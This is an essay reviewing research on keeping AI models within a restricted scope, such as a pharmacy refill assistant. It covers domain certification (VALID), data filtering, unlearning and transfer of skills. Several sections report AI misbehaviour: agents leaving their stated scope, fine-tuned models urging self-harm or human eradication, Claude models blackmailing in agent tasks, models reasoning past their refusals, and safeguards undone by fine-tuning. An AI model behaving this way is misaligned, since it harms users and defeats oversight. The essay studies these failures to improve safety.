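Both models kept to the rules in their final answers on preventive care. In the emergencies, all of GPT-4's responses and 52 per cent of Llama-3's gave a diagnosis or treatment specific enough to make the software a device. Adding 48 examples of permitted and forbidden output from the guidance of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, did not change the overall rates in emergencies. With the intern's plea, the examples seemed to make Llama-3 worse. Its rate of device-like answers rose from 36 to 76 per cent, while GPT-4's fell from 80 to 68 per cent. Each figure is based on 25 responses, so differences of this size between conditions are uncertain, but both models clearly failed to stay within the rules.

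Weissman and colleagues judged all the advice clinically appropriate, although their table of examples includes Llama-3 suggesting aspirin for an opioid overdose, which aspirin doesn't treat. Much of the other advice was what a bystander should do, such as calling an ambulance. A model that strictly followed its instructions and withheld that advice could have been worse for the patient. So the study is good evidence that instructions fail to enforce a scope, but it also shows the risk of making the scope too narrow.

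These models are old, and *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, a paper on liability for misdiagnosis by AI, points out that the FDA has since revised its guidance. More recently, Caldwell (2026), in *ScopeBench*, gave eight models 30 security-testing tasks in which the agent could reach its goal only by going outside the scope stated in its instructions. Depending on the model, the agent kept to the scope in 34.4 to 86.7 per cent of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 beat Sonnet 4.6 by 10 percentage points on hacking ability and by 35.6 points on keeping to the scope, so a more capable model can also be more obedient. In most jobs the goal conflicts less sharply with the rules, and a pharmacy would see a lower rate of violations. But even the best of the eight models went outside the scope in 13.3 per cent of cases.

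In an interview in Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, Weissman says it is very hard to keep a language model to the use for which a regulator approved it. Regulators could demand better ways of constraining the output or approve a model for medical decision support in general. He thinks general approval would probably be easier, but he also thinks nobody yet knows how to ensure safety over so broad a scope. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, want the FDA to intervene over ChatGPT Health, which in their view lacks real safeguards against large-scale use for other purposes.

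### A guarantee that covers every prompt

A test of instructions can cover only the prompts its designers thought of. In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) set out to prove a guarantee that holds for every possible prompt, including jailbreaks nobody has invented yet. They do this by examining the model's answers instead of the prompts.

They first divide up every text a model could produce. The target set contains the texts that belong to the job, such as answers to health questions. Much of the text outside it is harmless gibberish, so the forbidden set, F, contains only the out-of-domain texts that pose some risk, such as a coherent plan for tax fraud.

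Two definitions follow. Write L(y|x) for the probability that a model L produces the response y when it gets the prompt x.

- An atomic certificate covers one response. The model has such a certificate for y at level ε if L(y|x) ≤ ε for every prompt x.
- A domain certificate covers the forbidden set. The model has one at level ε if, for every y in F, it has an atomic certificate at level ε or lower.

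An ordinary language model has no useful certificate of either kind. No one can prove that there isn't some strange string of characters that makes it produce a given forbidden answer with near certainty.

To obtain certificates, Emde and colleagues add a second, much smaller model called the guide, or G, which they train from scratch only on in-domain text. For a health service, that text would cover rashes and blood pressure but not tax. G is used only to score responses. Given a response y without the prompt, it computes G(y), the probability that it would generate that text itself.

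The two models work together under a procedure called VALID.

1. The general model L reads the prompt x and proposes a response y, which is N tokens long.
2. The program computes log₂(L(y|x) / G(y)), which measures how much more likely the response is under L than under G.
3. If the result is at most k × N, where k is a threshold the developer has chosen, the user gets the response.
4. Otherwise the program discards the response and asks L for another. After T failed attempts it declines to answer.

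The threshold grows with N because the gap between the two models adds up token by token. With a fixed threshold, VALID would reject long answers merely for being long.

The guarantee takes only a few lines to prove. Pick any response y and any prompt x. In a single attempt, the user can receive y only if L proposes it, which happens with probability L(y|x), and if y then passes the test. Passing means that L(y|x) is no greater than 2^(kN) × G(y). So the chance of receiving y in one attempt is either zero or at most that amount. With up to T attempts it is at most T times as large. If M is the combined system, then

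M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y)

The bound holds for every prompt because G never reads the prompt x, so x does not appear on the right-hand side. An attacker can find a jailbreak that makes L much more likely to write the forbidden answer, but this widens the gap between L and G, and once the gap passes the threshold, the answer is blocked.

### A worked example

Suppose a forbidden answer is ten tokens long. Under some prompt, L gives each token a probability of 0.1, so L alone would produce the whole answer with probability 10⁻¹⁰. The guide was not trained on anything similar and gives each token a probability of 0.01, so G(y) is 10⁻²⁰. The developer sets k = log₂(5) and allows one attempt, so T = 1.

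With these values, 2^(kN) is 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million. The bound is 9.8 million × 1 × 10⁻²⁰, which is about 10⁻¹³. This is a thousandth of the 10⁻¹⁰ for L alone.

The comparison understates the bound's value, because 10⁻¹⁰ applies to one prompt and 10⁻¹³ applies to all of them. In the next table, the answer and the guide stay the same and the prompt varies.

| L's probability per token | Chance that L alone gives the answer | L's probability per token divided by G's | VALID's decision | Chance that the user receives it |
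|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10⁻¹⁷ | 2 | Accept | 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 0.05 | 10⁻¹³ | 5 | Accept | 10⁻¹³ |
| 0.1 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10 | Reject | 0 |
| 0.9 (a strong jailbreak) | 0.35 | 90 | Reject | 0 |

An attacker does best with the second row, where the answer only just passes, and that row matches the bound exactly. The strong jailbreak would succeed about a third of the time against L alone and never against the combined system.

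A legitimate answer passes the check because the guide also assigns it a fairly high probability. If L assigns each token a probability of 0.1 and G assigns each 0.05, the ratio per token is 2, well under the limit of 5.

### What the tests found

Emde and colleagues tried the method on three domains.

| Target domain | General model | Size of the guide | Sample of forbidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
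| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma-2-2b | 34 million parameters | Film reviews, an old Bible and other texts |
| Computer science news | Gemma-2-2b | 109 million | The same texts, and news on other subjects |
| Medical questions | Llama-3-8B | 184 million | Questions and answers on non-medical subjects |

They set k so that VALID wrongly rejected 10 per cent of in-domain text. In each of the three domains, 95 per cent of the forbidden samples then had an atomic certificate below 10⁻¹⁰. In the medical domain, the certificate for the median forbidden answer was about 10²⁴ times lower than L's probability of giving the same answer to an ordinary prompt. The certificates still separated in-domain from forbidden text less cleanly in the medical domain than in the other two, because many of the forbidden medical answers were short.

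Certifying the whole forbidden sample means wrongly rejecting more in-domain text, because the worst answer in the sample sets the level. Certifying the medical system at 10⁻⁵ meant wrongly rejecting 15 per cent of in-domain text. On PubMedQA, a benchmark of medical research questions, an answer counted only if L got it right and VALID let the correct answer through. The unrestricted model scored 73.4 per cent. The score fell to 66.7 per cent with a certificate at 10⁻⁵ and to 47.7 per cent at 10⁻¹⁰. A hospital might well accept the first drop, but the second would make the system useless for many purposes.

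They suggest that a company could choose a certificate level based on how many requests it handles. A service that handles ten requests a second gets about 300 million a year, so it would want a certificate at about 10⁻⁹ to keep forbidden responses to roughly one a year. That is near the strict end of the range they tested, where the drawbacks are greatest.

### What the certificate leaves open

The once-a-year calculation holds only for a single forbidden response, because a domain certificate limits the chance of each forbidden response separately, not the chance that the model gives at least one of them. The number of possible wordings grows exponentially with length. If there were ten million ways to word a piece of harmful advice, each with a bound of 10⁻¹³, the certificates would guarantee only that the chance of the model giving that advice in any wording stays below one in a million,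 which equals the whole in-scope harm assumed for the pharmacy. Emde and colleagues explain that they certify single responses because nobody can add up the bounds over the full set of forbidden responses.

Nobody can list the full set either, so the researchers check the certificate on a finite sample. The formula is valid for any response, including ones outside the sample, but its value may be higher for some of those than for anything the researchers tried. The proof covers every prompt, but researchers still have to sample which answers to check, as in ordinary testing.

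The bound is also weak for short answers, and answers about doses can be very short. In the worked example, each extra token multiplies the bound by 0.05, so it is 10⁻¹³ for a ten-token answer but 0.0025, or one in 400, for a two-token answer.

The proof works because the guide doesn't take the prompt as input, but this also means the guide can't check whether an answer fits the question. Emde and colleagues imagine a tax chatbot that says "Once a year" when somebody asks how often to shower. Without the question, the answer looks like a normal sentence about tax. At the pharmacy, "two" is a good answer to a customer who asks how many refills are left, but possibly a dangerous one to a customer who asks how many tablets to take at once. Emde and colleagues suggest training L to repeat the subject of the question in its answer, so that the guide can take it into account.

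That remedy won't help if a harmful answer uses the same vocabulary as a permitted one. A small guide model may not distinguish a sentence from its near opposite, such as "take this with alcohol" and "do not take this with alcohol". Emde and colleagues accept that VALID can probably stop a model from answering on other subjects but can't, on its own, make the model behave well. In a pharmacy, VALID would be good at stopping Python scripts, which do little harm, but bad at stopping wrong doses. It suits a service whose forbidden subjects are very different from its permitted ones.

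### Taking knowledge out

VALID filters a model's outputs but leaves its abilities intact. Anyone who downloads or steals the general model can run it without the filter. To guard against that, developers would have to remove abilities from the model itself.

One approach is unlearning, in which developers train a finished model further to make it lose a chosen ability, but the ability tends to come back. In earlier work, Jain and colleagues found that such training usually adds a thin "wrapper" around what the model can do, and that a little more training on a related task removes the wrapper. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers can consistently undo existing safeguards by training the model further, with no more than a few hundred updates to its weights.

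Safeguards can fail even without an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. It worked well at first, but quickly stopped working when they trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia articles. A company that adapted such a model to its own documents could accidentally restore the dangerous knowledge.

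O'Brien and colleagues therefore tried to keep the knowledge out from the start. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and removed documents related to biological weapons from the training data. A simple program first searched each document for words on a blocklist, and more than 90 per cent of documents passed without further checks. A small classifier was then used to choose which documents to drop from those with at least two listed words. This filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the blocklist caught, which removed 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training.

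The researchers measured the effect with questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model could score 46 per cent on the original multiple-choice test by always choosing the longest answer, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also scored each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on this harder version, and the researchers saw no loss on general tests outside biology.

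O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. The models withstood this, which was more than ten times as much training as earlier safeguards had withstood. The attack was still small in absolute terms, taking about 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think finding good text to train on may be harder for an attacker. The dataset and tests they used had cost their makers over $200,000.

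Filtering failed completely when the model was given a passage containing the answer. A filtered model then answered about as well as an ordinary one. It lacked the facts but could still read and reason, so a search tool could supply what the filter had removed. Circuit breaking did block this use of supplied text, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. But no combination stopped an attacker who both trained the model further and gave it the passage.

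O'Brien and colleagues see a use for this weakness in models that stay on the developer's servers. A company could train a model without knowledge of sensitive biology and connect it to a database of that information only when a vetted scientist is using it. The company would then have to guard the database instead of abilities inside the model, and access restrictions would supplement the model's narrowness rather than replace it.

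These models were small and performed worse than others of their size, and the tests measured knowledge of facts, not the ability to carry out a project. The results may not hold for a frontier model that can infer missing facts from those it has learned.

### Which abilities can be separated

Filtering is well suited to weapons biology because the relevant facts are precise and appear in a small share of documents. It seems to work much less well on tendencies, such as producing abuse or going along with harmful requests. Other researchers found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained with it, possibly because a model has to recognise abuse to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this applies to tendencies but not to technical facts, which would make the two sets of results consistent.

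Cyberattacks are probably a harder case than biology. Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's hacking ability to general skill at coding and reasoning, and a developer can't filter out programming and still sell a programming assistant.

Another option is to train a model on only one job. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) uses a toy problem to show why this can fail. A network receives a string of ones and zeros and must classify the number of ones in certain positions as odd or even. Four simple tasks each use a different group of four positions, and a fifth, harder task uses all sixteen. Of 40 networks trained on all five tasks, 27 learned the hard one, but none of the 40 trained on the hard task alone learned it, even after two billion examples.

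The likely reason is that a network with the broader training learns to solve the four small tasks first and then combines the answers. Without the small tasks, it has to find the pattern in sixteen positions at once. If real skills build on each other in this way, a developer who wants a model that is expert in one subject may have to teach it many others. Michaud and colleagues stress that the problem is contrived and that plenty of narrow systems need no broad training. Self-driving cars, for example, don't have to learn from a large body of general text.

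A developer could also train a broad model and then prune the parts that the job doesn't need. This would be easy if each skill had its own parts, but in the toy networks the skills often overlapped. After the researchers had pruned as much as they could without losing one skill, a little extra training often brought back some of another skill that they had meant to remove. They solved this problem in these small networks by training them further on the wanted skill before pruning, with a penalty that pushed each network to use fewer parts.

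Skills were no easier to separate in language models. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B to keep its ability to predict Python code, then trained it a little more on Python. Removing parts at random worked about as well as removing the parts that seemed least important for Python, so their method found no separate set of "Python neurons" to keep. Pruning was still a cheaper way to get a small Python model than training one from scratch. But the researchers did not check what else the pruned language models could do, so the result supports pruning as a way to save money but provides little evidence about safety.

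Companies usually make a specialised model by fine-tuning a general one, which improves it at the intended job without removing its other abilities. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that these general abilities conflict with the EU's rules on medical devices, under which a maker should define and estimate the risks of its product. Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change how a model behaves on unrelated ones.

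### Whether a narrow model would understand its job

The main objection to narrow models is that ordinary jobs need broad understanding. A customer might write to the pharmacy's assistant, "Mum's nearly out of her water tablets and we're away from Friday." The assistant has to know that water tablets are diuretics, that the prescription is in the mother's name and that Friday is the deadline. None of this is in the refill system. An assistant that had learned only from refill records would probably fail to understand the request, and the customer would phone the pharmacy instead.

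Refusing well also requires knowledge. If somebody asks how many of their tablets would be dangerous, the assistant should recognize a possible emergency and bring in a pharmacist at once. A model with no knowledge of overdoses might treat the message as a question about stock.

The objection is weaker when the job doesn't depend on open-ended language. Kinney's touch-tone menu took refill orders without any language understanding. A company should probably ask whether it needs a language model before it tries to make one narrow.

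Where a deployment does need a general model, VALID offers a compromise, because the general model keeps its broad understanding and the guide limits only what reaches the customer. Emde and colleagues found that the guide by itself performed much worse than the combined system. But the capable part of the system is still general, and the system's safety depends on a second program that somebody could switch off.

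Whether developers can do better may depend on how these models work inside. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a model's apparent generality may come from many separate skills, in which case engineers should in principle be able to move the ones they want into a smaller model. Or it may come from a single general method of solving problems, in which case a narrow model as strong as a general one could be very hard to build. Their experiments don't settle the matter. Skills overlapped in their networks, which makes it harder to take a model apart. Further training with the penalty did remove an unwanted skill from networks that had already learned it, so developers may be able to narrow a model after training it, but the researchers showed this only on the toy problem.

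## Whether competence and behaviour carry over to new settings

If skills overlap inside a model, as they did in Michaud and colleagues' small networks, then its performance on one job should be some guide to its performance on others. The four views of restricted claims differ largely over how good a guide it is. Researchers call it transfer when competence or behaviour carries over from the setting where a model learned it, or was tested for it, to another setting. If there is very little transfer, the pharmacy chain's tests on refills are no evidence about its assistant's answers on doses, and a claim limited to refills is the most the chain can honestly make. If there is a lot, the tests are informative about doses too, but limiting the assistant to refills restricts it less than the chain may think, because a model that is good at the permitted job will be good at many others.

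Safeguards and conduct may carry over to new settings, as competence may. Safeguards, such as a trained habit of refusing certain requests, may or may not work in a setting that the training did not cover. Training can also change a model's conduct more widely, and the model may become deceptive or callous in conversations unrelated to that training. The results for competence, safeguards and conduct are quite different, so a developer can't infer one from another.

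### What a model learns from mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of the model Qwen3-14B-Base only on mathematics. One copy learned by supervised fine-tuning, imitating worked solutions written by a larger model. Another learned by reinforcement learning, making its own attempts and earning a reward when the final answer was right. The researchers then tested both on mathematics, other reasoning subjects (science, programming, medicine and planning) and tasks that need less reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation. The average scores follow, in per cent.

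| Tests | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks with less reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 instead of 51.0, apparently by mistake, since the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised the model's planning score from 10.7 to 65.4 per cent and its programming score from 29.7 to 40.6 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning also improved planning, but it lowered the programming score to 21.9 per cent and the instruction-following score from 69.2 to 42.3 per cent. Such narrowing would be bad for the pharmacy, because its assistant stays on its job mainly by following instructions.

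Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 published models using a "transferability index", which divides a model's average relative gain outside mathematics by its average relative gain in mathematics. Models trained by reinforcement learning consistently scored higher. But a low starting score inflates relative gains. In the controlled experiment, the planning test alone accounts for almost nine tenths of the reinforcement-learning model's relative gain in other reasoning, and some of that gain may come from learning to give answers in the format the test requires.

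Later work suggests that supervised fine-tuning looks narrow mainly when it stops early. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), Ren, Wang and colleagues found similarly weak transfer after training the same base model for one pass through about 20,000 worked mathematics solutions. With eight passes, scores on several other subjects fell at first, then recovered and ended higher than they began. Programming rose from 37.5 to 55.1 per cent and graduate-level science from 44.1 to 63.3. A developer who tested the model during the dip would have wrongly concluded that the training helped only with mathematics. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that ordinary supervised fine-tuning transfers well if the prompts are varied and the solutions include written reasoning.

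The training material doesn't have to contain much knowledge. Ren and colleagues trained the model on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, and its programming score rose to 43.8 per cent and its science score to 53.0. They think it picked up general habits, such as checking its work and backing out of dead ends. Model size mattered a lot. The mathematics solutions that improved the 14-billion-parameter model in all areas tested did little for one with 1.7 billion parameters, or made it worse. If that trend continues, transfer should be greater in frontier models than in any of these experiments.

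Transfer can also be very lopsided. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a separate version of a 4-billion-parameter model on each of four subjects, then tested every version on all four. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
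| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

The model improved at mathematics whatever it was trained on. Yang and colleagues suspect that it had seen plenty of mathematics in its original training and needed only a little more training to improve. It improved far less at logic and puzzles without direct practice. Some of the science gains are also doubtful. Guessing would score about 25 per cent on the science test, which has four options per question, but the version trained on mathematics rose only from 10.7 to 19.6 per cent, so it was probably learning how to answer rather than learning science.

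The same researchers found that a second round of training can weaken skills a model gained in the first. A model trained only on science scored 38.3 per cent on the science test, but one that was then trained on mathematics scored 25.4 per cent. If a pharmacy's supplier updates its model to improve it at something else, the model could lose some of the competence the pharmacy had tested.

It is hard to predict from the names of two subjects whether a model's skill in one will carry over to the other. When Ren and colleagues trained their model on code, it scored 60.3 per cent on a mathematics competition, close to the 66.0 per cent it scored after training on mathematics. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) reports that, for models trained to pick the best of several candidate answers, training on mathematics helped with code but training on code did little for mathematics.

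The choice of teacher may affect a model's abilities more than the choice of training subject. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) examined on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and learns from a teacher model's assessment of them. Students that practised only on code or science questions generally got better at mathematics, and changing the teacher made a larger difference than changing the subject. If the pharmacy used a general-purpose teacher to train a small model on refill conversations, the student might pick up abilities that don't appear in those conversations.

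All these studies used fairly small models and mostly tests with one right answer. They are good evidence that training a model on one subject does not limit its skills to that subject. They are much weaker evidence about tasks that have no answer key, such as working out what a worried customer means.

### Where Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from

Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability led Anthropic to restrict its release, may be the most consequential case of transfer. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to hack, and that the ability followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. They tested it and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Opus 4.6 produced two working attacks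 in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

If this account is right, a company can create a dangerous ability without intending to, and the fact that a model was trained for ordinary programming doesn't rule out that it can hack.

*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a blog post, offers another explanation. Its author suspects that Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train the model directly on cyberattacks, but calls the post highly speculative and claims no inside information. Reinforcement learning would suit the task because checking whether an attack worked is much easier than devising one. The author also notes that the model improved far more in cybersecurity than in most other areas, and associates this pattern with targeted practice. The post doesn't address Anthropic's denial, which Carlini and colleagues had published four days earlier.

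The size of the jump is clearer than its cause. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit known flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI was less sure that the ability to find flaws had jumped too, since earlier models were already good at it and Anthropic's partners had also begun spending far more on the search. A jump concentrated in exploitation fits the theory of direct training, but it fits a general gain in autonomy about as well, because an attack often takes a long series of steps that all have to work.

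Anthropic's wording also allows for an intermediate case, in which a company trains a model to repair security flaws without ever asking it to attack anything. Carlini and colleagues say that the improvements that help a model patch flaws also help it exploit them, so the hacking ability would have carried over from a closely related task. Anthropic could clear this up by publishing how much of the training involved security, or by training a smaller model without those tasks and measuring how much hacking ability remained.

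The dispute matters less for a safety case than it seems to, because on either view a developer has to test for hacking, whatever the model was trained to do. The blog post's author thinks current models have a lot of spare capacity that focused training can quickly turn into skill, and expects freely available models to reach a similar level within about a year. On that view, a short training run would make a good programming model good at hacking. On Anthropic's view, it may already be good at hacking without that training.

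### Bad code and bad conduct

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure code, and the resulting model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recall in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for eradicating humanity. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment. It did not appear when they fine-tuned the model on secure code as a control, so training on code was not enough to cause it.

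The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that about 20 per cent of answers were misaligned on eight questions that the original researchers had picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions that the original researchers had fixed in advance, the figure was 6 per cent, which is still high for a model whose training examples contained only code.

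Fine-tuning on other material has had similar effects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data to show the effect. On 168 prompts from outside those fields, the models gave misaligned answers 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of the time. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. Adjusting the model's internal activity to push it towards honesty then lowered the rate to 20.8 per cent at best.

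Training data that look harmless can also make a model misbehave more widely. In a follow-up paper, *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) showed this by training models on facts that were harmless one by one but together suggested a particular persona. Anthropic mentions the paper in its risk assessment of Mythos Preview as an example of misalignment that reviewers can't detect by reading the training data. The company considers this danger less severe than some others because it sees no reason why a model misaligned in this way would misbehave consistently or strategically.

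In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model, trained on insecure code, write sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence that contained a number with unpleasant associations, such as 666, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model could become misaligned too. A company that trains its narrow assistant on another model's output would find it very hard to screen for this.

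### Why the rates vary so much

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models. They used 240 unfinished sentences that don't invite a harmful ending, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal of trust. The version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code replied that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun. The researchers counted only the difference between the two versions, to exclude any harm that comes from fine-tuning on code in general.

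Only 2 of the 12 models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed the effect in both training runs. Three others showed it in one run. The misalignment also tended to appear after a model had learned most of the task. By stopping training at the last point before it appeared, the researchers kept 93 per cent of the task performance on average, and they conclude that good training practice can avoid the problem.

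That is encouraging for a developer who fine-tunes a model for one job, but to know when to stop fine-tuning, the developer has to keep testing the model on questions unrelated to the job. A pharmacy that measured only the quality of refill conversations would see the score keep rising slowly and would have no reason to stop.

Other remedies may hide the behaviour without removing it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarises work by Dubiński and colleagues on three methods that developers use in practice. All three reduced misalignment, but some of what remained appeared only when a prompt contained certain cues, some of them harmless, so ordinary tests could easily miss it.

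Domingues and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with eight models, thirteen sets of training data and 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out test items from the same field as the training data. For each behaviour, they compared its rate before and after fine-tuning:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

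A model that deceived in 50 per cent of cases before the training and 75 per cent after it would have a shift of 0.5, because it moved half the way from 50 per cent to the worst possible rate, 100 per cent. Averaged over all behaviours and training data, the shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. When the researchers trained the models on the same prompts with good answers, the shifts were close to zero.

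These averages need careful interpretation. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so it may have got some items wrong because it had become less capable. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method left a large part of it untouched, which may explain why so little changed. Each combination had only one training run.

Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size and its susceptibility, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible. The two results are compatible, since the largest model in the first study has 70 billion parameters and the consistent cases in the second all had more than 200 billion. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes the effect as brittle. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but most of this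 improvement depended on the length of the training answers. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly misalign and realign models.

So bad conduct can spread from a narrow task to unrelated ones, but often it doesn't, and nobody can yet predict which models and data will cause this spread. The experiments also used training data chosen to be bad. The pharmacy's own transcripts would be mostly good, with perhaps some wrong doses, so fine-tuning on them is probably much less risky.

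Evidence about behaviour may not carry over from one model to the next either. Anthropic has deliberately tried to produce misaligned models and found that small changes to its normal training do not readily make a model coherently or subtly misaligned. But it ran these experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 models, and it says its confidence that the findings apply to Mythos Preview is significantly limited because that model is much more capable.

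### Whether refusals carry over

Ren and colleagues found that training on long mathematics solutions made their models better at science and programming but worse at refusing harmful requests. On a standard set of such requests, harmful queries succeeded substantially more often in all three models they tested. Refusals weakened much less when they trained the models on the same problems and final solutions without the long reasoning.

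The researchers also counted how often a model reasoned its way to helping, for example by stating that the answer was for educational purposes. The 14-billion-parameter model did this in 6.3 per cent of responses before training, 31.0 per cent after training on the short solutions and 67.3 per cent after training on the long ones. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to persist through obstacles and treated its own refusal as one. If so, the refusals failed because the model's competence at overcoming obstacles carried over to a new setting.

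These were base models, which had not yet had the safety training that commercial models get, so they had only a weak tendency to refuse in the first place. A developer would normally add safety training afterwards. But companies often fine-tune models that have already had it, and this can also make them less safe. Schreiber and Goldstein cite Rim and colleagues, who found that even harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by about 6.5 per cent in models of the most common design.

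Refusals can also weaken without further training when the situation changes, as they did in the emergencies in Weissman and colleagues' study. In Lei and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.3 refused far less often after it answered one off-topic question. A test that starts a new conversation for every question can therefore overstate how reliably a model refuses in a long session.

Models can behave in ways as agents that they do not in chat. Claude models have resorted to blackmail in agent tasks, and Anthropic believes this behaviour came from their original training and was not suppressed enough by later training. Anthropic also says that developers need diverse, properly balanced examples of both refusing and complying to train a model to refuse correctly in new situations. The pharmacy can't check whether its supplier's examples included customers who write in Spanish, or an assistant that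 can place orders, so it would have to test refusals in those conditions itself.

Counting refusals cannot replace testing behaviour. In Domingues and colleagues' experiments, average refusal rates changed by at most about six percentage points in any model, even where behaviour changed a lot. After fine-tuning, Gemma-3-4B refused slightly more often but also misbehaved more.

### When skill crosses the boundary and reliability doesn't

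AI models that do well on hard tasks can be unreliable on easy ones. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tests models with 2,876 short questions about images, chosen because people find them easy. The questions involve tasks such as counting objects, reading text and tracking movement, and the tested models showed consistent weaknesses. An assistant that can explain how a blood-pressure drug works may still misread the label in a customer's photograph.

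Uneven transfer is a problem for a restricted claim even if the model gets better on average. Consider a customer who asks the pharmacy's assistant about a dose, which is outside its scope. The chance that a wrong answer reaches the customer and is acted on is the product of three numbers:

P(acts on a wrong answer) = P(assistant answers) × P(answer is wrong) × P(customer acts on it)

The figures in the next table are invented.

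| Assistant | Answers | Wrong when it answers | Customer acts on a wrong answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 50% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Strong but uneven | 90% | 10% | 50% | 4.5% |
| Strong and reliable | 90% | 1% | 50% | 0.45% |

The second assistant makes a fifth as many errors per answer as the first, but it is nine times as dangerous because it nearly always answers and customers have more reason to believe it. To be no more dangerous than the first, it would have to be wrong only about 1.1 per cent of the time. Fluency and general knowledge carry over easily to questions beyond refills. The last few percentage points of reliability usually come from testing and correcting a system in the setting where people will use it, and the pharmacy has done that only for refills.

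This is a reason to doubt any developer who says that a competent model will be fine outside its scope, or that it won't be able to do much there. The pharmacy could change the first factor by training the assistant to pass such questions to a pharmacist, but it would then be relying on a safeguard, which it would have to test on questions about doses.

### How to find out what an in-scope test predicts

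None of these studies directly measures how well results inside the scope predict behaviour outside it, which is what the pharmacy needs to know. Researchers could test this by taking several dozen models from different makers, including versions of the same model with different fine-tuning, and giving each one the pharmacy's tests on refills and opening hours. Using only these scores, they would write down how well they expected each model to do on questions progressively further from the job. The nearest might concern doses of the same medicines, followed by other health problems and then by subjects such as Python. Some tests should be long conversations, and some should let the assistant take actions.

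The researchers would score competence, refusals and conduct separately, then compare each prediction with the guess that every model will perform at the average. If predictions from the in-scope scores don't beat that guess, the scores don't help distinguish safe models from dangerous ones outside the scope. The researchers should also build their prediction method on models from some developers and test it on models from others, because versions of one model resemble each other and would make prediction look easier than it is.

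Domingues and colleagues checked how well the original eight questions about emergent misalignment predict their own eight measures of conduct across 104 combinations of model and training data. Scores on the questions accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in hostility to humans but only 28 per cent of the variation in deception. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the questions, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 in their shift on at least one behaviour. A test about refills would probably predict conduct less well, since the eight questions were at least meant to reveal bad conduct in general.

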